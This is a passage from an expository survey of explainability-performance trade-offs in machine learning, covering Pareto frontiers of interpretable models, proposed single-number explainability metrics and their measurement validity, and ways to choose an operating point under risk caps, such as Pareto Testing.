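| 4 | 15 | 27 | **19** | 17 |
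| 8 | 12 | 36 | 20 | **16** |

The penalty is a weighted sum, and it cannot select the tree with three leaves, because that tree beats the two-leaf tree only when the penalty per leaf is below 2 and the four-leaf tree only when it is above 3. This can happen when two inputs matter mainly in combination, since the first extra split then improves performance little without the second. A threshold of three leaves would allow the three-leaf tree to be selected.

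*MurTree* (2020) accepts limits on both the depth of the tree and the number of questions. It stores solved subtrees, so it can return the best tree for a new penalty on tree size almost immediately. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) argues for a penalty over a depth limit, because nobody knows the best depth in advance and a tree within the limit can still have more leaves than it needs, but users have to guess the penalty too. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2020) puts a similar penalty on the size of a set of rules and warns that the best set may be empty if the penalty is too high.

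The same kind of search works for other pairs of goals. *MOSS* (Liu, 2025) keeps a set of rules short and computes the frontier between its accuracy and stability.

### Several interpretations of one black box

A team that wants to keep its opaque model can instead compute a frontier of post-hoc explanations. *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (Torfah, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of an aeroplane that follows the centreline of a runway using a camera and a neural network. A separate monitor uses the clouds, the time of day and the plane's starting position to decide whether to trust the network. The researchers wanted to imitate the monitor with small decision diagrams, which are trees whose branches can rejoin.

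Correctness here means fidelity, the diagram's agreement with the black box, measured on a sample of inputs. A diagram could score 1 by perfectly imitating a monitor that is often wrong. The explainability score rewards diagrams that have few nodes and use the inputs the user prefers. The search works as follows:

1. Ask a solver for an efficient diagram with an explainability score in a given range, at first the whole range.
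2. Rule out every combination of scores that is at least as good on both measures, since the diagram would not be efficient if one existed, and every combination that is no better on either, since the diagram dominates it.
3. Search the two remaining regions, one with more correct but less explainable diagrams and one with the reverse.
4. Repeat for each new diagram until the solver proves that the remaining regions contain nothing efficient.

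The paper shows three of the resulting diagrams.

| Diagram | Correctness | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.89 |

According to the third diagram, the network is reliable in the morning if the plane starts within 2.5 metres of the centreline, and at any time if it starts within 0.5 metres. This diagram scores 4 points lower than the second on correctness but 18 points higher on explainability, and most users would probably accept that trade-off.

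Torfah and colleagues object to combining the two measures because each choice of weights returns only one diagram and some diagrams may never be returned. In this example, weights can select all three diagrams. A weight on correctness between about 0.17 and 0.82 selects the third, a lower weight selects the first, and a higher one selects the second. The better argument for their method is that a team trying one weight after another can't tell when it has found every available diagram. When they ran Yu and colleagues' tool with 15 different weights, it found no counterpart to some of their own interpretations.

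The solver's guarantee covers only the sampled inputs. To extend it to the whole black box, the team calculated how many samples it needed:

samples = log(*N* / δ) / ε

where *N* is the number of possible diagrams, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails and ε is the margin of error. With δ and ε both at 0.05, a neural network that approves bank loans needed 365 samples. But this formula assumes that some diagram in the class reproduces the black box exactly, which is unlikely for a network with five hidden layers and a diagram with seven nodes. Without that assumption, the formula becomes 2 log(2*N* / δ) / ε², and the same guarantee would take about 15,000 samples. The solver's problem grows with every sample, and even with 608 the slowest search for a single diagram took 22 minutes.

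*Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that has a weaker guarantee to save time. The method spends half of its total time budget of 5 or 20 minutes on a fast random search for good decision trees. For each tree found, a solver then checks whether any other tree dominates it by a small margin, and substitutes the better tree if it finds one. Even if a tree passes this check, another tree might be much better on both measures. On some larger problems, this method returned usable trees where the 2021 method returned nothing.

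Their explainability score for a tree is

(*B* − *m*) × (*W* + 1) + the sum of the weights of the inputs in the tree's questions

where *B* is the largest number of questions allowed, *m* is the number used, and *W* is the highest weight that the user gave to any input. For the aeroplane, time of day has a weight of 4, starting position 3 and clouds 1. If the limit is five questions, a tree that asks once about clouds and once about position scores 3 × 5 + 1 + 3 = 19. A tree that asks once about time and twice about position scores 2 × 5 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 20. Joshi and colleagues intended smaller trees to come first, but this formula can rank a tree with three questions above one with two. An algorithm that computes the frontier perfectly will reproduce any such quirk in the measure.

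### Training a network that is easy to imitate

The two previous methods treat the black box as fixed. Charalampakos, Tsouparopoulos and Koutsopoulos (2025), in *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization with Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services*, train a neural network together with its surrogate, a readable model that imitates it. The surrogate in their experiments is a linear formula. The problem has two levels:

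choose the network to minimise [prediction error, disagreement with the surrogate]

where the surrogate is the one that disagrees least with that network

Disagreement is the average squared difference between the two models' outputs. In each round of training, the program first adjusts the surrogate to fit the current network. It then calculates which small adjustment to the network's weights would improve each of the two goals, and looks for a mix of the two adjustments that improves both. If no mix does, no small change can help one goal without hurting the other, and training stops.

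The table compares this with training the network alone and fitting a surrogate afterwards. The first two data sets use the F1 score, where higher is better, and the other two use squared error, where lower is better.

| Data set | Linear model alone | Network alone | Network trained jointly | Disagreement, network alone | Disagreement, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (F1) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.00001 |
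| MAGIC (F1) | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.00003 |
| Housing (error) | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.014 |
| Power (error) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0009 |

Joint training makes the network much easier to imitate. The abstract reports an accuracy loss of less than 3 percentage points, but on MAGIC the F1 score fell by 4 points, half of the network's advantage over a linear model. The smallest disagreements are also uncertain. On Adult, the reported spread is more than 300 times the average, so the claim of a 99% improvement is more precise than is justified.

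If the disagreement on Adult really is that small, the surrogate should predict almost as well as the network and much better than the linear model trained on its own. A company could then deploy the surrogate instead of the network. It would be worth checking the surrogate's accuracy before deploying either.

The method chooses a single compromise, so a company that wants a different balance has no setting to change. Charalampakos and colleagues compared it with nine fixed weights on two data sets. The fixed weights matched its low disagreement only when they put less than 0.3 on prediction, and accuracy then dropped significantly. Nine weights are too few to show that no weight would do better. The usual argument that a weighted sum can't reach a dented part of the frontier also assumes that the solver finds the best possible solution. According to *Mapping locally nondominated curves in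 multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026), a weighted sum can reach such a part when the solver finds only local optima, as it generally does with neural networks.

### Choosing how many examples to inspect

Some methods let the user adjust the compromise after training. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, start from a network that has already trained on many artificial tables of data. Given the labelled examples in a new table, it can predict the label of a new row without further training. They replace its last step, which is normally opaque, with a weighted average:

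prediction = *w*₁ × label₁ + *w*₂ × label₂ + … + *w*ₙ × labelₙ

The weights add up to 1, and training examples that the network places closer to the new case get more weight. If the user asks for the five nearest examples and four of those past borrowers repaid their loans, the model gives the new applicant a score of 0.8. A loan officer can then read the five files.

Some versions give a little weight to every example, so Miftachov and colleagues measure the effective number of examples by the perplexity of the weights, exp(−Σ *w*ᵢ log *w*ᵢ). It equals 5 when five examples share the weight equally. The table shows averages over 55 data sets, with perplexity as a percentage of the number of training examples.

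| Last step | Accuracy | Share of examples to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Five nearest examples | 81.28% | 0.28% |
| Number of nearest examples tuned for accuracy | 82.79% | 11.89% |
| Weights that fade smoothly with distance | 82.87% | 28.63% |
| All examples weighted equally | about 70% | 100% |
| Opaque network | 82.91% | not applicable |

Reducing the number of examples to five lowers accuracy by about 1.6 points compared with the opaque version. The tuned version loses only about 0.1 points, but for a table with 1,000 training examples, the loan officer would have to read about 119 files. A company therefore has to give up the last point or two of accuracy to get most of the benefit to a reader. The headline claim is that the method makes predictions inspectable with negligible loss of accuracy, but the versions with negligible loss are hard to inspect.

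The readable step also depends on an opaque one, as in the concept models for images. The officer can see which five borrowers the model used but not why the network treats them as similar. On a diabetes data set, Miftachov and colleagues found that the network's neighbours were much closer to the patient in glucose and body-mass index, the main risk factors, than the neighbours found by a standard method. This is encouraging, but it is one data set with 154 test cases.

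### When a plotted frontier misleads

Each point on a plotted frontier is an estimate, and selecting the best points favours lucky ones. Suppose a team tests 20 equally explainable controllers on 100 deliveries each, and every controller would complete 80% of deliveries in the long run. The best of the 20 will typically score about 87%, and only that one will appear on the frontier. The performance of a controller that learned by trial and error also depends on its seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, so a single training run may be unusually good or bad. The team can correct for both problems by training each design with several seeds and testing the apparent winners again on new deliveries.

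A frontier can depend heavily on the sample. When Torfah and colleagues increased the number of samples for the aeroplane's monitor from 333 to 555, the number of efficient diagrams fell from seven to five. For the bank's network, it fell from seven to four. Some of the diagrams that disappeared had probably seemed efficient only because of the inputs in the smaller sample.

A frontier can also make a new method look better than it is if less effort went into the competing methods. In Miftachov and colleagues' comparison, the version that uses five examples is slightly more accurate than XGBoost (81.28% against 80.99%), so on a chart it would seem to dominate a well-known black box. But XGBoost ran with its library's default settings, and tuning might well have put it ahead. Crook and colleagues' condition for development time, that each side gets equal effort, should apply here too.

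Extra computing can move the frontier. Miftachov and colleagues also tried a version of their network that needs less computing and treats training examples and new cases differently. With five neighbours, it was 78.96% accurate. Processing the training examples a second time, so that the network treats both alike, raised accuracy to 81.28% without giving the reader any more examples to inspect. On large tables, this second pass roughly doubles the time the network takes to process the data. Increasing model size can also move the frontier. Among the sparse language models, a wider network had both smaller circuits and better predictions. A developer who saw a frontier for only the narrower networks would have concluded that smaller circuits had to mean worse predictions.

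## Can explainability be captured by a single number?

A team can compute a frontier only after scoring each system's explainability. The frontiers computed so far used narrow measures, such as the number of leaves on a decision tree. Several researchers have proposed a single number for explainability as a whole. A buyer could then compare the explainability of a drone and a loan classifier, and a regulator could set one minimum for both.

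### Grades and penalties

In a preprint of 2019, Rosenfeld and Richardson propose grading a system from 0 to 1 on each of its goals. These may concern its performance, the explanation it gives or what the user understands. Each goal also has an importance, and the importances add up to 1. The total is a product:

utility = (importance₁ × grade₁) × (importance₂ × grade₂) × …

Multiplying the grades and importances together makes the total zero if any grade is zero, which suits requirements that a system must meet, such as fairness. But the importances don't affect which system scores higher, because they multiply every system's total by the same amount. Suppose one delivery robot gets 0.9 for performance, 0.5 for its explanations and 0.6 for operators' understanding, while another gets 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5. Their grades multiply to 0.27 and 0.28, so the second robot scores higher even if performance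 has an importance of 0.98. The usual fix is to raise each grade to the power of its importance. With importances of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the first robot then scores higher, by 0.81 to 0.69.

The total also mixes performance with explainability, so it can't be the explainability axis of a trade-off frontier. Someone also has to assign the grades, and Rosenfeld and Richardson concede that there is no accepted scale for how understandable or faithful an explanation is, and no agreed way to convert either to a number between 0 and 1. As a simplification, they suggest grading such goals as pass or fail.

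Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tries to fill this gap with four measures that a computer can calculate:

- *D* is the difference in performance between the black box and the best transparent model. In his example, a black box diagnoses cancer with 99.5% accuracy. If the best transparent model reaches 95.5%, the black box is justified only if the hospital values transparency at less than 4 points of accuracy.
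- *R* is the number of rules in the explanation. Each rule above a free allowance *c* costs a penalty λ. With λ = 0.005 and an allowance of one rule, an explanation with five rules loses 0.02.
- *F* is the number of input features, with the same kind of penalty. Rosenfeld suggests that about seven features might be free.
- *S* is stability. The developer resamples the data slightly, generates the explanations again and measures how similar they are, from 0 to 1. The penalty is λ × (1 − similarity).

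Rosenfeld also describes *D* as the gap between the agent's performance and that of the logic presented as its explanation. This gap is a poor test of faithfulness, because two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual patients.

He suggests that researchers could combine the four measures into composite scores but doesn't build one. The obvious way is to subtract the penalties from performance. Suppose a tree with nine rules makes 90% of deliveries on time, a list with five rules makes 82%, and the two are equal on features and stability. At λ = 0.005, the tree scores 0.86 and the list 0.80. At λ = 0.03, the tree scores 0.66 and the list 0.70. The ranking therefore depends on how much performance a rule is worth, which can't be determined from the rule count.

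Rosenfeld wants measures like these because user studies can mislead. People may be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't describe the system, and researchers may take their satisfaction as proof that the explanation works. He argues that his measures can't have this bias because they don't depend on the task or the method of explanation. But he leaves the values of λ and *c* to be set by theory or user studies, and any bias in those studies would carry over into the composite.

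### Counting the questions a text can answer

The most developed proposal comes from Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*. They follow the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who held that to explain something is to answer questions about it with the aim of producing understanding. Their degree of explainability, or DoX, estimates how well a text could answer many simple questions about a subject. The program works as follows:

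1. Take a list of the aspects that need explaining, such as "heart", "stroke" and "angina".
2. Split the text into short clauses and find the ones about each aspect.
3. Combine every aspect with every type of question, such as why, how, what, who and where. One result is "Why a stroke?"
4. Have a language model score how closely each clause matches each question. Discard clauses that repeat a better answer, and add up the scores of the rest.
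5. Average over the aspects, which gives one score for each type of question. Then average over the types of question, which gives the single number.

The sentence "angina happens when some part of your heart does not get enough oxygen" scores 0.29 against a list of six aspects of heart disease. It scores 0.57 for "why" and "how" but zero for "who" and "when". A sentence about a journal accepting someone's article scores zero throughout.

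Sovrano and Vitali tested the measure on a system that decides loan applications and one that predicts heart disease. They first compared each system's output with and without its post-hoc explanation. They then used aspects drawn from a quiz about each subject to compare the original page with and without an added set of web pages, 58 for loans and 103 for heart disease.

| Text scored | List of aspects | Loan system | Heart-disease system |
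|---|---|---|---|
| Output without explanation | System's own | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Output with explanation | System's own | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Output with explanation | Quiz | 1.19 | 0.21 |
| Output with explanation and web pages | Quiz | 18.75 | 21.59 |

The score rose whenever the researchers added relevant information, as they had predicted. In two studies, with 103 and 89 people, those who had the extra pages also did better on quiz questions that couldn't be answered from the original page. This is a lenient test, because almost any measure of the amount of relevant text would have passed it. The studies also compared only a very small amount of text with a very large one, so they don't show whether a text that scores 6 explains more than one that scores 5.

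In the table, the same heart-disease page scored 1.49 with one list of aspects and 0.21 with the other, so scores are comparable only if they use the same list. The score also has no maximum. Attaching 58 web pages to the loan system multiplied its score by 16, but few people would say it made the system 16 times more explainable.

The page about the loan scored almost as high for "where" questions (1.46) as for "why" questions (1.53), although a credit decision has little to do with places. When Sovrano and Vitali changed the language model, the page scored higher for "where" (0.73) than for "why" (0.64). Much of the score may therefore reflect how much relevant text the page contains, whatever question that text answers.

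DoX also assumes that the text is true, so Sovrano and Vitali say that anyone using it must check correctness separately. They call the final average "naive" because it treats every type of question as equally important, but think it is probably the only objective choice. They see DoX as a cheaper aid during development that can't fully replace user studies. *An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency in the Software Documentation* (2023), which concerns online platforms in the EU, describes the measure as a way to compare explanations in any written text once someone has defined what needs explaining.

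### A score for companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a well-known single score that people could easily mistake for a measure of explainability. It rates companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The indicators cover the source of the training data, how much computing and energy the company used, how it tested the model and how people use the model.

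*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the third edition of the index, scored 13 companies. The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in a middle group that averaged 36.

None of this measures how well people can understand why a model produced a particular output. A company could publish its data sources, energy use and test results even if nobody can explain its model's answers. A company that released a short decision tree could score badly because it said nothing about the data behind it.

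The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures disclosure, shows some of the difficulties of a single score. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first with revised indicators. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team also made several of them harder to meet. The set of companies changed too, so the fall doesn't measure a decline in openness alone. Individual disclosures are better evidence that some of the decline was real. For instance, AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

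Comparing two companies indicator by indicator can also reveal more than comparing their totals. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic discloses enough on all but two of the indicators on which OpenAI does, and on others besides. The two exceptions are a reward programme for people who report faults and a policy on keeping and deleting data. If those two are left out, Anthropic is at least as open as OpenAI however a reader weights the indicators, which totals alone could not establish.

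### What an ordinal score allows

In measurement theory, which studies what numbers can represent, a statement about scores is meaningful if it stays true under every permitted rescaling. For length, the permitted rescalings are changes of unit. If one table is twice as long as another in metres, it is also twice as long in feet, so "twice as long" is meaningful. An ordinal scale, such as the finishing places in a race, records only order, so any rescaling that keeps the order is permitted.

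Although eight rules are twice as many as four, the number of rules is at best an ordinal measure of how easy a list is to understand. It might rank lists from easier to harder, but nobody has shown that going from four rules to eight adds as much difficulty as going from 12 to 16. Most explainability scores have the same limitation.

This matters when someone adds such a score to another score. The table below uses the three decision diagrams that Torfah and colleagues computed for an aeroplane's monitor. Each weighted sum weights correctness at 0.2 and explainability at 0.8, and the highest total is in bold.

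| Diagram | Correctness | Explainability | Weighted sum | Explainability squared | New weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.882 | 0.903 | **0.844** |
| Second | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.756 | 0.504 | 0.591 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.89 | **0.892** | 0.792 | 0.814 |

Squaring the explainability scores keeps their order, so on an ordinal scale the squared scores are as valid as the original ones. But the third diagram has the best weighted sum before squaring, and the first diagram has the best one afterwards. The statement "the third diagram is the best compromise at a weight of 0.2" is therefore not meaningful.

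Squaring doesn't change the frontier, because dominance depends only on which of two scores is higher, and squaring preserves that order. All three diagrams are on the frontier before and after.

A minimum level of explainability also leads to the same choice after rescaling, provided the team rescales the minimum along with the scores. Suppose the team wants the most correct diagram with an explainability of at least 0.80. The first and third diagrams pass, and the team chooses the third because it is more correct. After squaring, the minimum becomes 0.64, the same two diagrams pass, and the choice stays the same. The team would choose wrongly only if it kept the minimum at 0.80, because the third diagram's squared score is below that.

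A team can adjust the weight to suit some scales, but not all. With the squared scores, any weight between 0.28 and 0.87 on correctness selects the third diagram. But if the explainability scores were rescaled to 1.00, 0 and 0.05, which keeps their order, no weight would select it. The third diagram would beat the first only with a weight above 0.77 and the second only with a weight below 0.56. A dent in the frontier that prevents a weighted sum from selecting an option can therefore result from the choice of scale.

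An ordinal score can therefore be used to rank systems or set minimum levels, but not in a weighted sum. Rosenfeld's penalties, the average in DoX, and a product of finely graded scores all need scores that convey more than order. Rosenfeld and Richardson's pass-or-fail version needs only order, because each grade records only whether the system reached a minimum.

### Does the number measure explainability?

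Even if the steps on a scale were equal, the scale might measure the wrong thing. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach discuss this problem in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). Nobody can observe a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending directly, so people infer them from observable things such as pupils' marks or arrests. Social scientists say a measure has construct validity if it captures the concept it is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into several kinds of evidence and apply it to fairness. People dispute what fairness means before they start to measure it, and they dispute the meaning of explainability in much the same way.

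One requirement is content validity, which means that a measure covers the whole concept. For explainability, that includes the audience. Schuff and colleagues point out that someone always explains something to someone, and that a heat map over a text may suit a developer but not an end user, even though both see the same information. They conclude that researchers can assess explanations objectively, but only within a group of similar people. Suppose a robot has a flashing light but no log, and passers-by understand it 90% of the time while investigators understand it 10% of the time. For a robot with a log but no light, the figures are reversed. Both robots average 50%, which doesn't match either group's experience of either robot.

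An average can also hide a failure on one property. Suppose the company replaces the robot's network but forgets to change its explanations. Operators will find the explanations as convincing as before, even though they no longer describe the network. If their plausibility score stays at 0.9 and their faithfulness score falls from 0.9 to 0.1, their average is 0.5. Explanations that score 0.5 on both would have the same average, but an accident investigator would much prefer them.

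Averaging would do less harm if the parts rose and fell together, as a pupil's marks in mathematics and physics tend to. Schuff and colleagues checked this with a factor analysis, which groups measures that vary together, on 15 systems that answer questions from Wikipedia. The measures fell into four groups:

- automatic scores for the answers, together with people's ratings of whether the answers were correct;
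- most of the automatic scores for the explanations, including the one that determines a system's place on the public leaderboard;
- people's ratings of how useful, usable and consistent the explanations were, with three automatic scores;
- the length of the explanation.

The leaderboard's score therefore belonged to a different group from every human rating. Fifteen systems is a small sample for this kind of analysis, and only four of 14 statistical methods indicated four groups, although no other number had more support. Still, a composite of length and the leaderboard score would combine two measures that barely vary together, and neither varied much with the human ratings.

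When measures of a system disagree, the system that ranks first can depend on which score is used. S2G-large came fourth among the real systems on the leaderboard's score and third on people's ratings of usability, but last on a score for how well the explanation contained the answer. FE2H on ALBERT was the best real system on every criterion tested, so using a single score to choose a system like that is harmless but unnecessary.

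The same study gives a reason to doubt that an explanation's size deserves a fixed penalty. One artificial system gave correct answers and cited every sentence of the ten articles it had received. People rated it slightly more usable than a system that gave the same answers but cited only the relevant sentences (0.86 against 0.83). The difference may be chance, since each system had only five raters, but Rosenfeld's *R* would have strongly favoured the second system.

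A measure should also have discriminant validity, which means it doesn't track something other than the concept. DoX looks weak on this criterion because its scores for "why" and "where" suggest that it tracks the amount of text.

Jacobs and Wallach also include the consequences of using a measure. If a regulator required a minimum DoX, the easiest way to comply would be to attach more web pages. If it capped the number of features, a developer could merge several into one. Rosenfeld allows a constructed feature to count as one if users understand it equally well, but his count doesn't measure whether they do. In either case the score would improve while understanding stayed the same or got worse, as seems to have happened when teams competed for places on the Wikipedia leaderboard.

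### One audience, one task, one test

These objections are much weaker against a score that applies only to a stated audience, task and test. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for objective measures of whether explanations change what people do, based on clear goals for the system, its audience and its explanations. Without such measures, researchers struggle to compare results or build on one another's work. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, report on a seminar whose main themes included the need for standardized metrics and the importance of context. These themes are compatible if the standard specifies the context.

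Suppose the robot company shows 30 trained operators the same 40 scenes after each software update and asks them whether the robot will stop. They are right 78% of the time before one update and 66% after it. The company can conclude that its operators now find the robot harder to predict in these scenes. It can also refuse to release any version that scores below 75%.

A share of correct predictions has its own unit, so the 12-point drop is meaningful in a way that a drop of 0.12 on a general explainability scale would not be. Because the score has a unit, the company could also include it in a weighted sum if it had decided how many correct predictions an on-time delivery is worth. The monitorability score for language models is similar, because researchers calculate it for a specified monitor and specified properties of the model's behaviour.

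The company still can't conclude that operators have become 12 points worse at catching errors, or that an investigator would find the new version harder to understand. It also can't keep using the same 40 scenes, because operators would memorise them and developers would tune the robot to them. It needs new scenes of similar difficulty, and some that the developers never see.

An automatic score can play the same role if somebody has checked it against results from people. Schuff and colleagues recommend repeating the check periodically, because the score may match those results less closely as developers work to improve it. They also warn that a result for schoolchildren may not hold for researchers. If the list of aspects and the language model are fixed, even DoX could show a developer that the manual contains nothing about one aspect. The separate scores for each aspect would be more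 useful for this than the average, because the developer needs to know which aspect is missing.

### A level for each audience

IEEE 7001, a transparency standard for autonomous systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, defines separate levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for several groups of people instead of using a single number. The groups include users, bystanders, the bodies that certify a system as safe, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For example, one level for users requires that they can ask the system why it has just done something, and the next requires that they can ask what it would do in a given situation.

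The table compares two invented robots for three of these groups.

| Group | Minimum set by the city | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bystanders | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Accident investigators | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | 8 | 7 |

Robot A has the higher total, but it fails the minimum for investigators, while robot B meets every minimum. The total isn't meaningful anyway, because the levels are ordinal and level 3 for a user isn't necessarily worth the same as level 3 for an investigator. From the separate levels, the city can see which robot it can license, and the maker of robot A can see what to fix.

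The city still has to decide which level each group needs. The levels also mostly concern what information or functions the maker has to provide, which is easier to inspect than whether people understand them. A button that explains the robot's last action shows that an explanation is available, but the city would need researchers' tests for explanations to find out whether the explanation is faithful or helps an operator catch a mistake.

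### Ranking without weights

Minimum levels separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones, but they don't rank the acceptable ones. Schuff and colleagues propose a leaderboard that ranks systems on several scores without combining them. It works as follows:

1. Find every system that no other system dominates. These form the first front and share first place.
2. Remove them and find the systems that none of the remaining ones dominates. These share second place.
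3. Repeat until every system has a place.

The method uses only the order of scores, so it works for questionnaire ratings, and its results stay the same under any rescaling that preserves order. Schuff and colleagues also expect it to be harder to exploit than a single score, because a team that over-optimizes one score will often do worse on another. As indirect support, they cite experiments in which managers made better decisions when their pay depended on several measures of a goal instead of one.

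They tried the method on the 15 Wikipedia systems with six human measures: usability, mental effort, usefulness, correctness, consistency and the time people took. Eight systems tied for first place, six tied for second and one came third. One of the first-place systems had ranked 63rd on the public leaderboard, while one of the second-place systems had ranked 16th.

More than half the systems tie for first place, so the ranking is not very informative. The more scores there are, the harder it is for one system to dominate another. If the six measures were unrelated and had no ties, about 13 of 15 systems would tie for first place by chance. Schuff and colleagues therefore advise adding scores only when there are enough systems to compare. With automatic scores, which overlap a good deal in what they measure, the same 15 systems spread over seven places.

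A more serious problem is that one of the eight systems in first place was artificial and gave random answers. It ranked there because it supported those answers with the right sentences from Wikipedia, and no other system was at least as good on all six measures. A system can therefore reach the first front by doing well on one measure while failing on the one that matters most. Schuff and colleagues acknowledge that a team could exploit this by optimising a single score, but add that a system can't create a new front this way, because it would have to dominate all the previous leaders.

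Minimum levels would solve much of this problem, and they too need only an ordinal scale. If the leaderboard had first excluded every system whose answers people rated as mostly wrong, the system that gave random answers would not have shared first place. A buyer would still have several systems to choose from, each better than the others at something.

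## How should an operating point be chosen for a given tolerance of risk?

No option on the frontier beats the others at everything, so the choice depends on what the explanation is for. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes a "Validation View", under which a tool that has proved accurate and reliable needs less explanation, and an opposing "Explanation View". The two views differ partly on what explanation is for. If an explanation is meant to prevent harm, its value depends on how many errors it helps people catch, which a company can estimate.

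### Counting the errors that get through

Suppose overseers watch a company's delivery robots and can override them. For each controller,

errors that get through = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

The company can choose between an opaque controller and an explainable one that errs more often. All the figures here are invented.

| Controller | Error rate | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
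|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 2% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Explainable, helpful explanations | 3% | 60% | 1.2% |
| Explainable, weak explanations | 3% | 30% | 2.1% |

With helpful explanations, the explainable controller is safer even though it makes 50% more errors than the opaque one. Overseers miss 40% of its errors, so it stays safer until its error rate reaches 4%, when its uncaught error rate is 1.6%, the same as the opaque controller's. With weak explanations, the opaque controller is safer. If the explainable controller's error rate is 3%, overseers have to catch about 47% of its errors for the two controllers to be equally safe.

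The company can measure the error rate in ordinary tests, but the share of errors caught depends on the overseers. Experiments have often found that explanations don't raise that share, and showing people the formula for apartment prices lowered it. The company therefore has to measure the share with its own staff, on the errors that each controller makes, and count how often they override a correct action. The explainable controller's advantage in the table is 0.4 percentage points, so it disappears if the explanations cause wrong overrides in an extra 0.4% of cases.

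If nobody can intervene in time, the explainable controller's error rate stays at 3%, compared with 2% for the opaque one. The opaque controller is then better on uncaught errors, but explanations can still help with investigation, repair and contestability. Suppose engineers can trace the explainable controller's errors and remove a tenth of those remaining each month, while the opaque controller stays at 2%. The explainable controller has the lower error rate from the fifth month, but its total number of errors doesn't fall below the opaque one's until the tenth. Whether that is acceptable depends on who gets hurt in the meantime. The value of contestability is harder to measure in errors. A cyclist who fell while avoiding the robot may need an explanation to dispute the company's account, even if the robot never makes the same mistake again.

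### Caps, tails and minimum levels

A company can express its tolerance of risk as a cap, such as "at most 2% of trips may end in an error". It can then use the threshold method, but set the limit on harm instead of explainability.

A cap on the number of errors counts every error equally, so a company may prefer to weight errors by severity. Expected loss is the average loss over all trips, with each possible loss weighted by its probability. Conditional value at risk is the average loss over a stated share of trips with the largest losses, such as the worst 1%.

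Suppose an ordinary error costs £200 and a severe one, such as scraping a parked car, costs £1,000. On 0.1% of trips, the opaque controller makes a severe error that nobody catches. The remaining errors of the explainable controller with weak explanations are all ordinary.

| Measure | Opaque | Explainable | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips with an error | 1.6% | 2.1% | Opaque |
| Trips with a severe error | 0.1% | 0% | Explainable |
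| Expected loss per trip | £4.00 | £4.20 | Opaque |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of trips | £280 | £200 | Explainable |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of trips | £80 | £84 | Opaque |

The opaque controller's worst 1% of trips consist of the 0.1% with a severe error and another 0.9% with an ordinary one, averaging £280. The explainable controller does better if the company looks at less than the worst 2% of trips, and worse if it looks at more. A company that cares about the worst cases therefore needs to specify what share of trips that covers before it can choose between the controllers.

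Tail measures also need a lot of data. To be 95% confident that severe errors happen on fewer than 0.1% of trips, the company would have to run about 3,000 trips without one. After 200 trips, a controller may look safe in the tail only by chance.

The company may also owe people a minimum of explainability, regardless of what it would gain by ignoring it. For example, a city might require a record that lets an investigator find out why the robot moved. A controller without that record is then unacceptable, even if it has the lowest expected loss. The minimum should be defined for a specific audience and purpose. The company can first rule out options that fall below this minimum, then those that exceed any caps on harm, and choose among the rest on performance. If none remain, it has no acceptable operating point and needs a better controller.

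### Checking a cap with Pareto Testing

As with the points on a plotted frontier, a setting that meets a cap in a test may only have been lucky. Pareto Testing, which Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, introduced, deals with this problem. The user chooses the cap α and a tolerance δ, which is the probability of ending up with a setting that breaks the cap. The method works as follows:

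1. Divide the test cases into two separate sets.
2. On the first set, find the settings on the Pareto frontier.
3. Still on the first set, calculate a p-value for each of these settings. This limits how likely such good results would be if the true risk were above the cap. If there are several caps, use the largest p-value. Rank the settings from the lowest p-value to the highest.
4. On the second set, test the settings in that order. Accept each one whose new p-value is below δ, and stop at the first that fails.
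5. Among the accepted settings, choose the one that does best on the goals without a cap.

The fixed order makes this efficient. A team can't accept any unsafe setting without first accepting the earliest unsafe one on the list, and the probability of that is at most δ, however long the list is. A simpler correction would divide δ equally among the settings. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues had 6,480 settings and a δ of 10% in their experiments, so that correction would have required a p-value below about 0.0015% for each setting.

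Suppose the robot company wants the smallest decision tree that lets errors through on at most 2% of trips, with δ set to 10%. The company has four trees on the frontier and 2,000 trips in the second set.

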